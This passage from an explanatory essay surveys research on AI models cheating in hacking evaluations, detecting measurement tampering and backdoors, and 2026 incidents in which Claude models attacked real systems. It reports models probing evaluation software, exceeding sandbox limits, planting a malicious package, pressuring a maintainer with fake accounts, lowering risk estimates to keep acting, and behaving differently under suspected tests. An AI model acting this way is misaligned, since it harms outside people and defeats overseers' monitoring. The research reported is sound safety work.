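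The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, checked whether models cheated in hacking exercises. Each exercise hides a string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated network. Producing the flag is supposed to show that the agent broke in. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines that weren't the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI used another language model to find these attempts and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may miss some.

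More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so these results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. AISI thinks the rate of cheating depends heavily on how each developer trains its models. It also warns that a more capable model could do more damage even if it cheated no more often.

One exercise was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system. This set off a security alert but caused no harm. The plant's designers created a similar situation when they raised the minimum chance of a clean reading to 0.99, which only dishonest plans could meet.

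Asking the models what they had done was an unreliable check. They called their cheating wrong in less than half of cases, and often claimed it was allowed. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

The independent evaluator METR (2025) released a dataset called MALT for measuring how well monitors catch bad behaviour by agents on software and research tasks. It contains 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models, of which 7,179 are public. Since METR prompted some of the behaviour, the dataset can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

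Reward hacking occurs when a system earns its training reward without doing the task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

### A diamond in a Python list

If a model fakes a good result, its internal state may still contain information about what really happened. In 2023 Roger and colleagues used a small version of the diamond vault to test whether a detector could find that information. Their vault is a list in a Python program, and it initially contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code that can change the list or the vault's other features. Three measurements then check whether the shiniest object is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word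 "Diamond".

In one case, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, which passes the hardness check. The protector has already rewritten the other two checks so that they pass too, so all three measurements are good even though the diamond is gone.

The training data contained 5,000 trusted cases, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted cases, 40% were real successes and 10% were fakes that passed every check. The detector never received the true labels for the untrusted cases. This setup resembles the position of a designer who understands simple plans well enough to rule out tampering but can't follow complicated ones.

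The score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Suppose the detector gives 9, 7 and 4 points to three real successes, and 6 and 2 points to two fakes. There are six ways to pair a real success with a fake, and the real success has more points in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5.

The team first trained a small language model to predict the measurements from the code. They then looked for signs of tampering in the model's internal numbers, mostly with probes, which are simple classifiers that take those numbers as input. The best probe learned from cases where two checks passed and the third failed, since somebody had probably tried to tamper with all three and failed. The team hoped the probe would also recognise tampering that made all three checks pass.

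| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Learns to separate cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | Learns to separate trusted successes from all untrusted cases that passed every check | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrains the model to predict the overall result, leaving out untrusted cases that passed every check | 0.89 |

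The team also trained detectors on the true labels to find out how well a method could do if the answers were known. Their paper is inconsistent about how close the other methods came to this ceiling. The team writes in the discussion that these methods almost matched it, but reports in the account of the diamond results that none came close.

A user also has to decide which scores are low enough to reject. The team estimated this cut-off without true labels by treating the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real successes. They aimed to let 5% of fakes through, and with the best probe, 3.8% got through.

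It is less clear that the probes were finding the model's knowledge of the diamond. When the team replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the scores were quite similar. This suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the dataset and little on its prior knowledge of Python.

### Auditors and wrong functions

The other three datasets were harder. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target. In some stories the system planned to earn the money, and in others it planned to fool the auditor, for instance with a fake bank website. GPT-4 also predicted what an auditor would find by visiting the website, phoning the bank and checking the transactions. Probing for evidence of tampering worked best but stayed far below the nearly perfect ceiling. Some simpler methods that relied on the trusted cases did worse than guessing because they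 tended to rank fakes above real successes.

The best method failed on a variant of the stories in which the text stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe may have learned to detect whether the auditor would notice something, which is close to the human simulator's mistake in the vault problem. Training a whole model from scratch to predict such evidence worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.9 and 0.95.

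The third dataset was an artificial text-editing exercise. Probing for evidence of tampering beat the simple methods on it, but again did worse than a detector trained on the true labels. The fourth dataset contained programs and their tests, including the function that doubles instead of adding. No method beat the simplest ones on this dataset, and all of them did far worse than a detector trained on the true labels. The team attributed the low scores mainly to how poorly the models predicted both the test results and whether a program was correct.

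Roger and colleagues note that the last two datasets contain no failed tampering that left strong evidence. The aquifer plan leaves no such evidence either, because it never makes the river sensors disagree, so a probe trained on conflicting readings would have nothing to learn from. The team hoped to build measurements that are clearly reliable as long as nobody tampers with them, but the river sensor is an unreliable measure of the groundwater even without tampering.

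### Models trained to be unreliable

Researchers later tried to detect when a model was working in an unusual way. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained "quirky" models that answered as accurately as possible if the prompt began with "Alice:". If it began with "Bob:", the models used a fixed method that was only sometimes right. A detector had to use the model's internal state to tell the two cases apart, without any examples labelled as Bob's.

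*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes the 2023 method. Probes at every layer of the model estimate whether a statement is true, and their outputs together form a list of numbers x. From Alice's answers to easy questions, the researchers calculate the average list μ and a table Σ of how the numbers vary together. They then score a new answer by its Mahalanobis distance,

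√[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

which measures how unusual the list is compared with Alice's. Suppose there are two layers whose outputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both outputs are 1 above average, the distance is about 1.03. If one is 1 above and the other is 1 below, the distance is about 4.47. Each output is equally far from its own average in both cases, but the layers normally rise and fall together, so a disagreement between them is much stranger.

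This simple method scored 0.95 on average across the quirky datasets, on the same kind of scale as the diamond experiments, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned their quirks well. But in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks. They thought such methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but not yet for high-stakes ones.

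*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a method that estimates how far trusted data accounts for what a model does with a new input, and flags inputs where the connection is weak. The paper tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted to make a model misbehave. On language models, the method scored above 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, including cases where an attacker had disguised the model's internal state well enough to defeat older detectors.

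This is impressive progress, but a planted backdoor differs from tampering that a system discovers for itself. Roger and colleagues argue that a model can predict tampered measurements well only if it tracks what really happened, whereas a backdoor works without that information. High scores on backdoors therefore don't show that a detector could extract a model's information about the diamond. A warning that an answer is abnormal also doesn't provide the correct answer, so if a detector flagged a clean reading at the plant, somebody would still have to test the water.

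### Attacks on real computers

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

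The rule "Don't attack real systems" depends on a hidden state, because a real server and a good simulation can send back the same text. A model has to infer which it is dealing with. To check how well the models did this, Anthropic compared what they wrote about the evidence during the incidents with how separate copies of the same models judged each piece of evidence on its own.

| Model | Evidence it described as real during the incident | Evidence that separate copies judged to be real |
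|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| An internal research model | 31% | 66% |

The two rows aren't quite comparable, because the second covers only a period when the research model was investigating whether the internet was real. Still, both models could recognise most of the evidence out of context, but usually explained it away or ignored it while pursuing the task.

The internal research model's behaviour closely followed its stated belief. Near the end of its run, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. It backed off every time Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated. The model seems to have had a rule against attacking real companies,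 but the rule did not prevent attacks while the model believed that the companies were simulated.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. Whether an attack is authorised is also a hidden fact, and the model rarely questioned its assumption. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead.

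Mythos 5 is a harder case because changing what it wrote about the world often didn't change what it did. In replays, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of them. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

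One explanation is that the model avoided harm only when it was certain the harm was real. A limit of 5% on the chance of damage would be much stricter than that. But Anthropic also found that the model's estimates could change when it was questioned. When asked for the chance that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. More generally, when Anthropic challenged it after it had admitted some risk of real harm, it retreated 56% of the time to certainty that everything was simulated, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. A limit on the estimated chance of harm is not much use if the model lowers its estimate whenever the limit would stop it from acting.

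### Doubts that the model didn't write down

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 doubted its environment was simulated, using a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into short English descriptions. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. But the model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that its answer would be private, in 27% of answers compared with 13% for an ordinary question.

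These results changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. After Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first disclosed three of them in July, the company attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it said that it had relied too heavily on those statements. When Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads the models' reasoning on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor also treated the systems as simulated because of that reasoning, and raised no alarm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

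In a separate incident, AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

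*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A detector that read the model's beliefs perfectly would not have prevented these attacks, because the plan also has to be rejected when the model correctly believes it would harm real people.

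### Models that suspect a test

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low previously, and gives the incidents as the reason for the company's greater uncertainty.

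Language models now very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In its own audits of the finished model, Anthropic used the model's internal state to look for cases where awareness of a test also shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

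A blogger, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results make it look safer than it is. But a model that thinks nothing in a test is real may behave worse there than it would elsewhere, as Mythos 5 perhaps did. An inspector who knows only how often a model suspects a test can't tell which way to correct the results.

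### From language models to explicit planners

None of these experiments tested an agent that predicts its observations under each plan and picks the plan with the best prediction. A language model that changes a test may have worked out that the change would produce a pass, or training may have rewarded similar actions. Researchers can't list the plans it considered or determine an observation law for each one, so its cheating rate is a poor guide to what an explicit planner would do. The plant's software, for example, picks the replay every time if it is choosing the plan most likely to give a clean reading.

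The detectors may also do worse against a planner, because Roger and colleagues tested them on fixed sets of cases in which nothing was trying to evade detection. Their best probe missed 3.8% of fakes. If a planner could try 100 different forgeries against a detector with that miss rate, and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.962¹⁰⁰, or about 98%.

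In another respect, an explicit planner could be safer than Mythos 5. If its world model is separate from its goal, the goal of finishing a task doesn't lower its estimate of the harm, and engineers can check that estimate before the software acts. They would lose some of this protection if they used a language model as the world model and asked it about the aquifer halfway through a long job. Anthropic found that a reminder to stay within the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop immediately 90% of the time if it came last in the model's context, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.
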